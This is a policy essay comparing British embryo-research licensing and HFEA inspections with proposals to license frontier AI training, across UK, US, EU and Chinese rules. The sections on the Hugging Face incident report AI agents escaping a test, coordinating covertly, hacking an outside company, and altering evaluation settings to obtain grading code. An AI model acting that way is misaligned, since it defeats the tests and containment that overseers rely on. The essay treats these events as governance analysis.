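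Inspectors write reports, and the Licence Committee or, for more routine cases, a panel of HFEA staff makes the decision. The HFEA's *Latest decisions on clinics* covers August 2025 to July 2026. In that period the two bodies renewed nine research licences, each for the full three years, and granted two new ones for a single year. They adjourned one request to change a research licence and refused no research application. As with the voluntary authority's record of one refusal in 54, it is hard to tell whether the regulator is lenient or applicants avoid submitting weak proposals. Niakan's file suggests the second, because the reviewers made her do a good deal of work before the committee met.

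An HFEA price list (2022) sets the research fee at only £500 for a small project and £750 for one that derives stem cells. Most of the regulator's money comes from clinics, which have paid £115 for each chargeable IVF treatment since April (HFEA, 2026). IVF patients therefore indirectly pay for much of the supervision of embryo researchers. Fees and bank interest made up about 85% of the regulator's revenue in 2025–26, according to the HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). The same report gives an average of 60 working days from the day of the inspection to a licensing decision.

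The HFEA's *The fertility sector 2024/25* (2025) counts 19 establishments with research licences. Its *Embryo research project summaries* describe more than fifteen current projects, including one at Cambridge that would grow embryos to day 13. Britain had fifteen centres doing embryo research in 1988, so the number of laboratories has barely grown. With so few applications, a regulator with 88 staff can read each one closely. Frontier AI has even fewer applicants, so in this respect it suits licensing well.

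### The same steps for a training run

Suppose Parliament made it a crime to train a model above some compute threshold without a licence, and a frontier developer applied for one. The table takes the application through the same steps as Niakan's and adds a step for evidence of safety, which she did not have to provide.

| Step | Niakan's project | A frontier training run | Agreed content? |
|---|---|---|---|
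| Application | Aims, methods, embryo numbers, consent forms | Planned compute, data, expected abilities, security, tests | Largely, since safety frameworks cover much of it |
| Purpose | Three from the statutory list | A general-purpose model fits almost any list | None |
| Necessity | Only human embryos will do | No smaller or existing model will do | None |
| Ethics approval | Research ethics committee | No equivalent body | None |
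| Outside review | Two scientists | AISI or independent testers | Partial |
| Inspection | One laboratory | Data centres, security, staff | Partial |
| Evidence of safety | Hardly needed | The main question | None |
| Person responsible | Niakan | A named executive | Yes, borrowed from banking |
| Duration | Three years | One run or one model | None, but easy to settle |
| Appeal | Appeals committee, then court | The same | Yes |

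The role of "person responsible" would be the easiest part of embryo research licensing to copy. Since 2016 British banks have had to name the senior managers who answer personally to regulators for each part of the business. An AI developer could do the same for training and for security. At present an executive such as OpenAI's safety chief answers only to the company.

The tests of purpose and necessity would be much harder to apply to frontier AI. A licence for one research project makes sense because Niakan could say what she wanted to find out. Developers train general-purpose models because nobody has to choose their uses beforehand, and the abilities that help a model find a drug may also help it design a toxin. A regulator could still ask whether an existing model would serve, but that would mean deciding whether the country needs another frontier model. No legislature has given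 an official that job, and ministers might welcome the power for the wrong reasons.

Reviewers would be scarce, because the people who understand frontier training best mostly work for the applicant's competitors, and the applicant would not want them to read its methods. Niakan's reviewers, by contrast, saw her full plan, and the HFEA then published a detailed account of it. AISI could do some of the reviewing, because it already tests models under confidentiality. Ethics committees for AI barely exist. Google announced an outside advisory council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it just over a week later after a row about its members.

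### What would count as safe enough

The committee that considered Niakan's application did not have to decide whether gene editing was safe, because nobody would be born from the embryos and a mistake would only have spoiled an experiment. The HFEA does have to weigh safety when an embryo will become a child, and it moves slowly in those cases. It allowed clinics to apply to offer mitochondrial donation, which uses a donor's healthy mitochondria to prevent inherited disease, only after expert panels had reviewed the evidence four times between 2011 and 2016.

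An AI regulator would face the safety question with every application, and no body of experts has agreed on an answer. Engineers in the nuclear industry write a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a particular plant is acceptably safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer might make into four types. The developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it.

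The first argument has been the easiest to support, because testers can show that a model fails at dangerous tasks, but it gets weaker as models improve. The second depends on containment, and OpenAI's agents escaped theirs in July 2026. The third requires confidence that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, which no current method establishes. The fourth relies on advisers, so someone must then show that the advisers can be trusted.

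Even with a perfect measurement of risk, the regulator would have to choose how much to accept. For industrial sites, British safety regulators treat a one in 10,000 yearly chance of death as about the most that a member of the public should bear, and one in a million as broadly acceptable. Nobody can confidently calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model. Developers who name "intolerable" risks in their frameworks define them by what a model can do, and seldom by probability.

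China shows that a regulator can set a pass mark when it knows what it wants to prevent. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment and registration. Under a technical standard published in 2024, testers must ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. But the test mostly covers forbidden content, especially political content. An examiner can mark an answer by reading it, which is far simpler than judging whether a model would help cause a disaster in the future.

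### Permission to build or permission to release

Niakan needed permission before she edited any embryos, although she did not intend to make a product. Most AI law applies later, when a developer releases a model. China's rules exempt developers who do not offer their models to the public. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, although developers of the largest models may have to notify the Commission before training ends. A company can therefore do nearly everything that worries people about internal deployment without asking for permission.

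The HFEA judges the person, the premises and the plan, without judging the results in advance. A training licence could work the same way. The regulator would check that the developer can keep the weights secure, has planned its tests, and will pause at set points for the results. Niakan's staged plan is a good model for this. There is a decent argument for waiting until release, since before training there is no model to test and an official would have little to go on, but a staged plan does not require anyone to predict what the finished system will do.

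Early proposals for licensing frontier AI covered both development and release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) proposed that governments develop safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards, possibly through licences. It suggested that a licence might be appropriate for wide release and perhaps for development too, but warned that a badly designed scheme could stifle innovation. Its authors came from universities, policy institutes and several frontier AI companies. Two months earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a US Senate committee that an agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to take the licence away.

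Other writers prefer the approach used for medicines, which regulators call approval regulation. The company runs required experiments, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may sell the product. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubted that simply copying this approach would work, since an AI model is harder to define than a pill, experts disagree about which harms to test for, and the harm can spread well beyond the customer. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, addressed some of these problems by proposing a scheme for only the largest projects, in which scrutiny would begin before training and continue after release. This is closer to embryo law than to medicines law because the regulator would be involved from the start.

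The most detailed current text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July. It would require developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to have an outside auditor check each year that they do. These requirements would apply to companies with a model above 10^26 operations, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The framework would have to cover decisions about internal use as well as release, which goes further than most existing law.

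Its licensing provisions are unusual because they apply to the organisations that check AI developers. An Under Secretary of Commerce would license "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess whether the largest developers manage catastrophic risk adequately. These are developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An applicant for a verifier's licence would submit its methods and show that it is independent of the industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models that the verifier had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

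This arrangement is a clever answer to the shortage of official expertise, and it gives verifiers a reason to be strict. But the standard of safety is still vague. The bill defines adequate protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It counts only incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage as catastrophic. Under that test, someone who expects AI to bring very large benefits, such as a cure for cancer, could approve almost any model. Officials could also raise the compute threshold but not lower it, although improving efficiency gives them more reason to lower it.

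### The American approvals of 2026

While Congress considered bills, the Trump administration began deciding case by case. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to selected organisations. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that led to a voluntary framework for frontier developers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the general public on 9 June, according to its announcement. Three days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable. Export controls restrict what foreigners can obtain, but these in effect withdrew the models from the public altogether.

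OpenAI then introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said openly that officials had asked for this. Altman called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. In early August officials reportedly finished the framework but did not publish it.

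The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) is the fullest account by a critic. The Center, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system with no statute behind it, though no single step created one. It points out that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its consent was hardly free. The Center also worries that secret criteria could let a president favour one party, for example by allowing its national committee to use a new model before an election and excluding the other party's.

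The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On the administration's account, the framework is voluntary, OpenAI agreed to a request, and Commerce used a separate power to protect national security. That account is legally coherent, because the order only denies creating a licence and the export controls do not rest on it. It is less convincing as a description of what happened to the two companies, because a request is less clearly voluntary when the official making it has just taken a competitor's product off the market.

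The Center, one of the critics, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Such a law would be much closer to the HFE Act. Niakan knew before she applied which tests she had to meet, and the reasons she passed are public. Anthropic had no published criteria to meet, and the main American export control statute exempts decisions under it from most ordinary judicial review.

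Still, the episode weakens the familiar objection to licensing that the government could never act fast enough. Officials took twelve days over GPT-5.6, while the HFEA takes about twelve weeks after an inspection. The officials were fast partly because they did not have to publish anything or give reasons, and a proper licence would take longer. By November Anthropic was selling a newer version of Fable, so the June controls did not keep the product line off the market for long.

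### Incumbents and capture

Altman's support for licensing in 2023 made many people suspicious of it. In October 2023, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued that large companies were promoting fears about AI to get laws that would hurt open-source competitors. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues also warned in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that licences could entrench the leading companies, and they doubted that officials had the technical means to run such a scheme.

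The worry that licensing would favour the market leaders seems exaggerated if only frontier training needs a licence. Anybody who can pay for one of the largest training runs can pay for a licence application, and the threshold for very large developers in the FRONTIER Act would leave out nearly every start-up. The worry is more serious for companies a little behind the leaders, especially those that publish open-weight models. A company that sells access to its model could comply with a rule requiring every licence holder to monitor its users, but a company that gives its weights away could not. Such a rule would favour the market leaders even if the regulator had good safety reasons for it.

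Another risk is capture, in which a regulator gradually comes to see things as the companies it regulates do. Embryo law guards against this with the lay majority, separate inspectors and decision-makers, and published minutes. These are worth copying, though a lay majority might be less useful for AI. A bishop is well placed to judge whether research respects the embryo, but most lay members would have to rely on experts to interpret a test of an AI model's knowledge of biological weapons. Lay members could still insist that experts explain themselves in ordinary language, and they would be less likely than former engineers to want a job with the applicant.

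The HFEA's funding gives it a financial interest in the activity it regulates. Because clinics pay per treatment, its income fell in 2025–26 when they treated fewer patients, and it is now reviewing its fees. A regulator that charged AI developers by the size of their training runs would likewise earn more when they trained more. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, since developers would choose and pay their own auditors. The bill bars developers and auditors from holding a financial interest in each other, but company auditors have long worked under similar rules and still sometimes approve bad accounts to keep a client.

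### Free-speech law

In the United States a licence for AI might also be unconstitutional. American courts at least sometimes treat code as speech, and they are very hostile to laws that make a speaker get permission first. The closest precedent concerns export controls on encryption software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish such software, which the government said required a licence. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges held that the scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules, so the court never gave a final answer.

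Supporters of licensing can reply that people run a file of weights rather than read it for its ideas. In 2001 another appeal court upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that Congress could regulate what code does even if the code is also speech. Training looks even less like speech than publishing, because the developer has not yet communicated anything. By this reasoning, an embryo-style licence for training would be safer in court than a licence for release, and a licence to publish open weights would be the most vulnerable. But the argument has a limit, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on ink and paper, which are not speech either.

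US courts consider how officials decide as well as what they regulate. The Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that a state could require licences for films only if the censor decided quickly, carried the burden of proof and faced prompt review by a judge. It has also struck down permit schemes that let officials refuse for any reason they liked. Unpublished criteria would be hard to defend under either rule, so the informal approvals of 2026 look more open to legal challenge than a statute modelled on the HFE Act would be.

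British law leaves much more room for licensing than American law does. The European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply, protects free expression but allows proportionate restrictions for public safety, and it expressly permits governments to license broadcasters. Parliament could require licences for training runs in Britain with little legal risk, but the largest developers are American and could challenge any similar law in the United States.

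## Inspection, incident reports and penalties

Kathy Niakan received her licence based on a plan. The HFEA checks whether licence holders follow their plans by inspecting their laboratories and requiring them to report accidents, and it can revoke their licences. No British regulator has these powers over frontier AI development.

### What happens on an inspection

The HFE Act requires the HFEA to inspect licensed premises at least once every two years. Treatment clinics usually hold four-year licences, so each is inspected about halfway through and again when it applies to renew. The HFEA arranges renewal visits in advance, but it can also inspect without notice, as it did for five narrowly focused inspections in 2024/25.

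Before visiting a clinic, an inspector reviews its data, documents and patient feedback to decide what needs checking in person. Each inspector looks after a set group of clinics, which the HFEA says builds knowledge and good working relationships. Those relationships could make inspectors lenient, and the main protection is that other people decide on the licence. The most serious cases go to the Licence Committee, which has a lay chair, according to the HFEA's *State of the fertility sector 2023/24*.

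On site, inspectors compare the records with what is in the building. They might pick names from the storage log, ask staff to find the matching samples in the freezing tanks, and check that each patient's written consent to storage has not expired. They also check how staff label dishes, whether the tanks have working alarms and whether the clinic has enough qualified people. In a research laboratory, the main document is the embryo log, which records where each embryo came from, whether the donors agreed to its use, when it began developing or was thawed, and when the experiment ended.

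Inspectors come every two years, so they are very unlikely to be present on an embryo's fourteenth day, and the fourteen-day rule relies on a log that the laboratory writes itself. The log is hard to fake because the clinic that passed on the embryos has its own list of them and the donors have signed consent forms. A scientist who wanted to hide an experiment that ran past the limit would have to make all these records agree and persuade colleagues to keep quiet. If the HFEA suspects a crime, it can ask a magistrate for a warrant to search the premises.

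Inspectors grade each failing as "critical", "major" or "other". Too few suitable staff can be a critical failing, and storing embryos after the patient's consent has expired is a major one. The person responsible must reply to each finding and fix the problem by a deadline. Inspectors can also record "observations" where a clinic departs from guidance without breaking a rule. The HFEA told clinics in a newsletter that they need not respond to observations and that these would not affect their licences.

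### Inspections and incidents in figures

| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 104 | 88 |
| Failings found | 226 | 131 |
| Critical failings | 6 | 6 |
| Failings per inspection | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Incidents reported | 581 | 792 |
| Grade A (most serious) | 1 | 0 |
| Grade B | 202 | 224 |
| Grade C | 289 | 443 |

The HFEA attributes the drop in failings largely to fewer inspections. But inspections fell by 15% and failings by 42%, so most of the drop must have some other cause. Clinics may have improved, or inspectors may have become more lenient or recorded more problems as observations. The count of failings also excludes laboratories that only do research, so it provides hardly any evidence about embryo research.

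The law requires clinics to report incidents, as the HFEA's *Quality and methodology report* explains. Putting the wrong embryo in a patient would be Grade A, while an email sent to the wrong patient is usually Grade C. The total kept rising after the years in the table and reached 961 in 2025–26, according to the HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026).

The HFEA welcomed the earlier rise. It thinks serious accidents at two clinics in 2023/24 may have made the others report more diligently. This is plausible, because nearly three-quarters of the extra reports in 2024/25 were Grade C, the kind a careless clinic would be most likely to leave out. Forty-two clinics reported nothing that year, and the HFEA warns that this does not mean they are safer. If Britain required AI developers to report incidents, the first few years would probably also bring an alarming increase in reports,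 and ministers would have to avoid treating the company with the most reports as the most dangerous.

### The Leeds mix-up

In 2002 it emerged that a white couple had had mixed-race twins after fertility treatment at a Leeds hospital. An embryologist had injected the woman's eggs with sperm from another man, whose wife was a patient at the same unit. The High Court later ruled that he was the twins' legal father, although they stayed with the couple who were raising them. The hospital found out only because of the children's appearance, and the mistake might have gone unnoticed if the two men had looked alike.

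The government's Chief Medical Officer asked Brian Toft, a specialist in why organisations have accidents, to investigate this case and three other incidents at Leeds. In his 2004 report, Toft blamed human error in a poorly designed system and criticised the regulator as well as the hospital.

Double witnessing followed. Whenever staff collect, move, mix or transfer eggs, sperm or embryos, a second person must check the names and sign the record at the time. This is now routine, and inspectors look for the signatures.

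In a 2005 paper with Hugo Mascie-Taylor, a senior doctor at the Leeds hospitals, Toft described a weakness in this kind of safeguard, which they called "involuntary automaticity". People who repeat the same check many times a day start to see what they expect to see, and the second person then signs without really looking. Many clinics have since added electronic tags to their dishes, and an alarm sounds if two patients' samples are on the same bench. The alarm doesn't depend on staff staying alert, but someone still has to put the right tag on the dish.

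### Between a warning and closure

In March 2024 the HFEA suspended the licence of Homerton Fertility Clinic, a National Health Service clinic in east London, after freezing errors led to the loss of a small number of patients' embryos. BioNews' *UK fertility clinics safety improves despite major incident* reports that this was the year's only Grade A incident and the first since 2019/20. The hospital said it had started making staff work in pairs so that two professionals checked every step. Patients had to wait or go elsewhere while the clinic was shut.

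The HFEA has very few options short of suspending a licence, which is a severe penalty. It can advise a clinic or press it to improve by a certain date, but it cannot fine anybody. Its formal powers are to add conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it, and it may add conditions or suspend only if it has grounds to revoke the licence or suspects that it has. The HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023) argues that this threshold is so high that a clinic can go on falling short for longer than it should.

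Twins and triplets are the biggest health risk in IVF. The HFEA has reduced the number of multiple births by working with doctors and patient groups, but it has no direct power over the few clinics whose rates are still high. It also cannot stop clinics selling unproven "add-ons", extra treatments that patients often pay for themselves. It can only publish ratings of the evidence for them. Ian Craft's quarrel with the voluntary authority in 1987 was also about how many embryos to transfer, so regulators have had too few powers to deal with this problem for nearly forty years.

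A clinic can delay a decision further by appealing, because decisions other than suspensions do not take effect until the appeal ends, which can take many months. The HFEA's powers apply only to licence holders, so it could do nothing when Apricity, an online company that arranged fertility treatment without needing a licence, closed suddenly in December 2024 and some patients lost thousands of pounds.

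The HFEA wants to add milder penalties to its powers, including fines, which would go to the Treasury. It repeated the request in *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for peers. Some consultation respondents worried that rich clinics would treat fines as a cost of doing business or pass them on to patients. The HFEA replies that fines work in other sectors and that it would keep its stronger powers as well. This reply seems right, since the objection is to relying on fines alone.

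The HFEA has a weaker case for ending compulsory two-yearly inspections. It says it would rather spend the time on clinics that worry it, which in theory is more efficient. But a fixed minimum protects inspections from budget cuts. A 2024 independent review found that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes in England, was doing far fewer inspections than before the pandemic. When the HFEA assessed its own processes in light of that review, it listed inspecting every clinic within a set time as one of its strengths.

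### What an AI inspector would have to see

An AI inspector would also have to check records against what they describe, but would learn little by walking round a data centre, because nearly everything worth checking is in files that the developer controls.

For training runs, the inspector would need records of which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. The inspector could check these against electricity bills and, if the developer rents its computers, the cloud company's invoices. This would work like the embryo log, because a developer hiding a large run would have to falsify both its own records and somebody else's.

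An inspector would need more than a summary of test results. They would want the full transcripts, including the failed attempts, and the chance to rerun some tests. They would also need to confirm that the model staff and customers are using is the one that passed the tests, a problem of identity similar to the one at Leeds. A developer can compute a fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. An inspector could then match the fingerprint of the tested model to that of the model in use, much as an IVF clinic matches tags.

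Internal deployment would be the hardest activity to see from outside. The inspector would need a list of the unreleased models in use, the tasks staff give them, the systems they can reach, and the actions that need a person's approval. In a letter that the prime minister read to MPs on 30 November 2026, AISI warned that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that this appeared to be speeding up development. The transcript is in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

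To check security, inspectors would have to find out who could copy the weights and hire people to try. Logs of what AI agents have done should be kept on machines that the agents cannot alter. Inspectors would also have to look at how people supervise those agents. An engineer who approves several hundred actions a day is in the position of the second embryologist, and a complete set of approvals may not mean that anyone checked the actions.

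The timetable and rulebook for HFEA inspections would not carry over to frontier AI. OpenAI had a successor to its shelved model on sale within weeks, so a visit every two years would miss entire generations of models. The United States keeps resident inspectors, with on-site offices, at its nuclear power stations, and a handful of frontier developers could have the same. HFEA inspectors also work from a published code of practice, while people who study AI safety still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, as Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. AISI published technical guidance in October on gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models, according to Daws (2026) in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. Such guidance could become a code, but for now companies can ignore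 it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR published an independent investigation in August, which is the closest thing so far to an outside inspection of a frontier developer. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

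According to the first reports, the agents were looking for the answers to their assignment, but METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. This matters to anyone who relies on tests, because an agent that learns what the examiners reward could adjust its behaviour in any test they run, whereas stealing an answer spoils only one result.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It also disclosed a second episode, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November. On 19 July, five agents building on the work of others got into OpenAI's own research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and obtained private grading code. An HFEA-licensed laboratory would have had to report an incident this serious, and an inspector would probably have arrived soon afterwards.

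METR's work was valuable because it examined what the agents wrote and why they acted, which requires records that are not public. But METR is a private organisation. It investigated after the event and could not have forced OpenAI to hand over anything, and no licence depended on its findings. OpenAI deserves some credit for cooperating with an investigation that made it look bad. A less confident company could have refused, leaving the public with only the company's own account.

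British politicians had few ways to find out more. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements existed for such incidents and whether he thought voluntary commitments were still enough. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also questioned whether Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, while taking a lobbying job at Anthropic. Unlike HFEA members, Clifford did not license anybody, but a country with few AI experts will often need people who have ties to the companies.

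### People who talk to outsiders

Inspectors visit rarely and see what the laboratory shows them, so the HFEA also depends on staff to report problems. Its inspectors leave leaflets in clinics explaining how to raise a concern. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers in Britain who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes and dangers to health and safety. In 2025–26 the HFEA investigated 13 allegations from whistleblowers, some of which were outside its remit, and dealt with 98 complaints from patients.

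AI researchers have no equivalent body to take concerns to. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

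If an AI company and an employee disagree about whether the employee told METR too much, outsiders can't tell who is right. The company can have good reasons to control what its staff disclose, particularly where a careless disclosure would help somebody misuse a model. Under the HFE Act the question would not arise, because inspectors have a legal right to the records. METR has no such right, so the company decides how much its employees may tell METR and can punish them for saying more.

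California's 2025 law only partly solves this. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff who work on serious safety risks and report a grave danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. These recipients do not include outside evaluators such as METR. The simplest fix would be to add approved evaluators.

On 13 October former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that they had left over safety concerns. The committee put their evidence straight to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, as it reported in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Such testimony is useful, but former employees no longer see the logs, and the companies can answer that things have changed since they left.

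### Who can demand access

AISI sees more of the companies' unreleased models than any other British body, but only because the companies allow it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of weaknesses in models before release and with attracting technical staff who could earn more in industry. They also warn that its access has been under threat. An evaluator that relies on goodwill has reason to worry that a harsh verdict will lose it access to the next model. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow.

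The government took one step towards compulsion in October 2026, when ministers, who had been declining to bring in an AI bill, tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece on UnHerd, reports that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run their own tests and impose sanctions if they refused. The clause would cover these companies as critical suppliers, for instance when an energy company or data centre uses their models.

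Smith complains that ministers added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament very little time to examine it. This is a fair criticism, because Parliament spent six years arguing about the Warnock Report and should at least have a proper debate before it lets ministers inspect foreign companies. Her economic argument is less certain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. But the British figure dates from a time when no British law dealt specifically with frontier AI, so other rules or commercial choices must explain much of it.

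The clause also has a gap that she does not discuss. If the power depends on an essential service using the model, it applies only once the model is in use, like most British rules on AI. It would be hard to apply to a model that a company runs only inside its own offices in California, or to agents in a test, like those in July.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict or withdraw them from the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, it can request access to a model through the ordinary interface or by deeper technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. It can also fine providers that refuse access. These powers are much closer to the HFEA's than AISI's are, and the HFEA has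 been asking for the power to impose fines.

The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, the Commission had asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models.

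Some lawyers think the Act does not cover such tests, because it exempts work done before a model goes on the market. The Commission can reply that the exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", and that this test involved a real company, Hugging Face. But the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and this was not one. Much may depend on whether the models involved were already on sale in some form. Embryo law avoids this dispute because it was written partly to control research.

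American proposals rely more on auditors, like the yearly ones in the FRONTIER Act, and on fines. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would put testing in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and anyone who deployed an advanced system without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. For a company with annual revenue of $30 billion, a full year of the minimum fine would be about 1.2% of revenue, or $365 million, while the EU's maximum fine would be $900 million. A firm that believed it was about to overtake its rivals might consider either sum affordable, so regulators would also need the power to halt a model.

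California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the law's definition of such an incident concerns death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. The attack could still count as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which lawyers could dispute for a long time. The HFEA's Grade C avoids this kind of argument because clinics must report small mistakes as well as disasters. California sued OpenAI on 16 November without relying on the reporting rules, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

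### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

Two days later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report on Britain's own arrangements. The committee praises AISI but points out the limits of relying on goodwill. A company can still refuse to let officials test a model before launch, keep an incident to itself, or do nothing when officials think its model is unsafe and it disagrees. It lists ten gaps, and embryo law covers the equivalent of most of them, though not all of them well.

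| Gap in Britain's AI rules | Nearest equivalent in embryo law |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm and risk | Acts that no licence can allow, such as passing 14 days |
| No legal power to get access to models | Right to inspect premises and records |
| No independent check on safety claims | HFEA inspectors and outside reviewers |
| Weak control of training, containment and internal use | Licence needed before anybody makes an embryo |
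| No proof of safety required before release | Expert reviews before clinics offer a new technique |
| No compulsory incident reports | Legal duty on clinics to report |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | Suspension or loss of the licence |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Ban on placing most genetically altered embryos in a woman |
| Poor liability and redress | Mostly ordinary claims for negligence |
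| Weak protection for whistleblowers | General employment law and an HFEA reporting line |

The committee does not think one law could fill all ten gaps, so it suggests five approaches that would work together: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It also wants a government that answers to Parliament to decide how much risk to accept. Inspectors could then enforce a standard set by elected people, as the HFEA does, instead of one the companies wrote for themselves.

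Some of these gaps would be much easier to fill than others. Compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers need no scientific advance and only a small staff, and Parliament could legislate for them without deciding how dangerous AI is. They would also give a future inspector somewhere to start. The power to halt a model needs more thought. The HFEA seldom closes clinics, partly because doing so hurts patients in the middle of treatment, and switching off a model that hospitals and businesses depend on could hurt far more people. A regulator whose only strong power was to switch a model off might never dare to use it, so it would also need the power to issue fines and to restrict a single use or group of users.

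Proof of safety before release is the most difficult requirement. In a letter that Andy Burnham made public on 30 November, AISI told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If AISI is right, a law that demanded such proof would either block the most powerful models or push the regulator into accepting weaker evidence as proof.

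## Changing the rules when the science changes

If Parliament did demand proof of safety from AI developers, it would have to define that proof using the tests of the day, and both the tests and the models would soon change. The HFE Act has had the same problem since 1990 with its definition of an embryo and its list of research purposes. Advances in biology have made the wording outdated several times, and judges, ministers, Parliament and the HFEA have each adapted it, at very different speeds.

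### Judges and the meaning of "embryo"

Scientists made Dolly the sheep, born in July 1996, without sperm, by replacing the nucleus of an egg with one from an adult cell. The Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", so on a literal reading it did not cover a cloned human embryo, and anybody could have made one without a licence. Ministers had assumed that the Act covered cloned embryos. Hansard (2001) records a minister telling the Lords that, according to government lawyers, a court would look to the Act's purpose, which was to regulate the creation and use of embryos.

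The ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion party, challenged that assumption in 2001. It did not want unregulated cloning, but a gap in the law might have forced Parliament to reopen the whole Act. On 15 November the High Court accepted the party's literal reading of the Act. Ministers rushed out a short bill making it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. The Lords debated it eleven days after the ruling, and it became law on 4 December.

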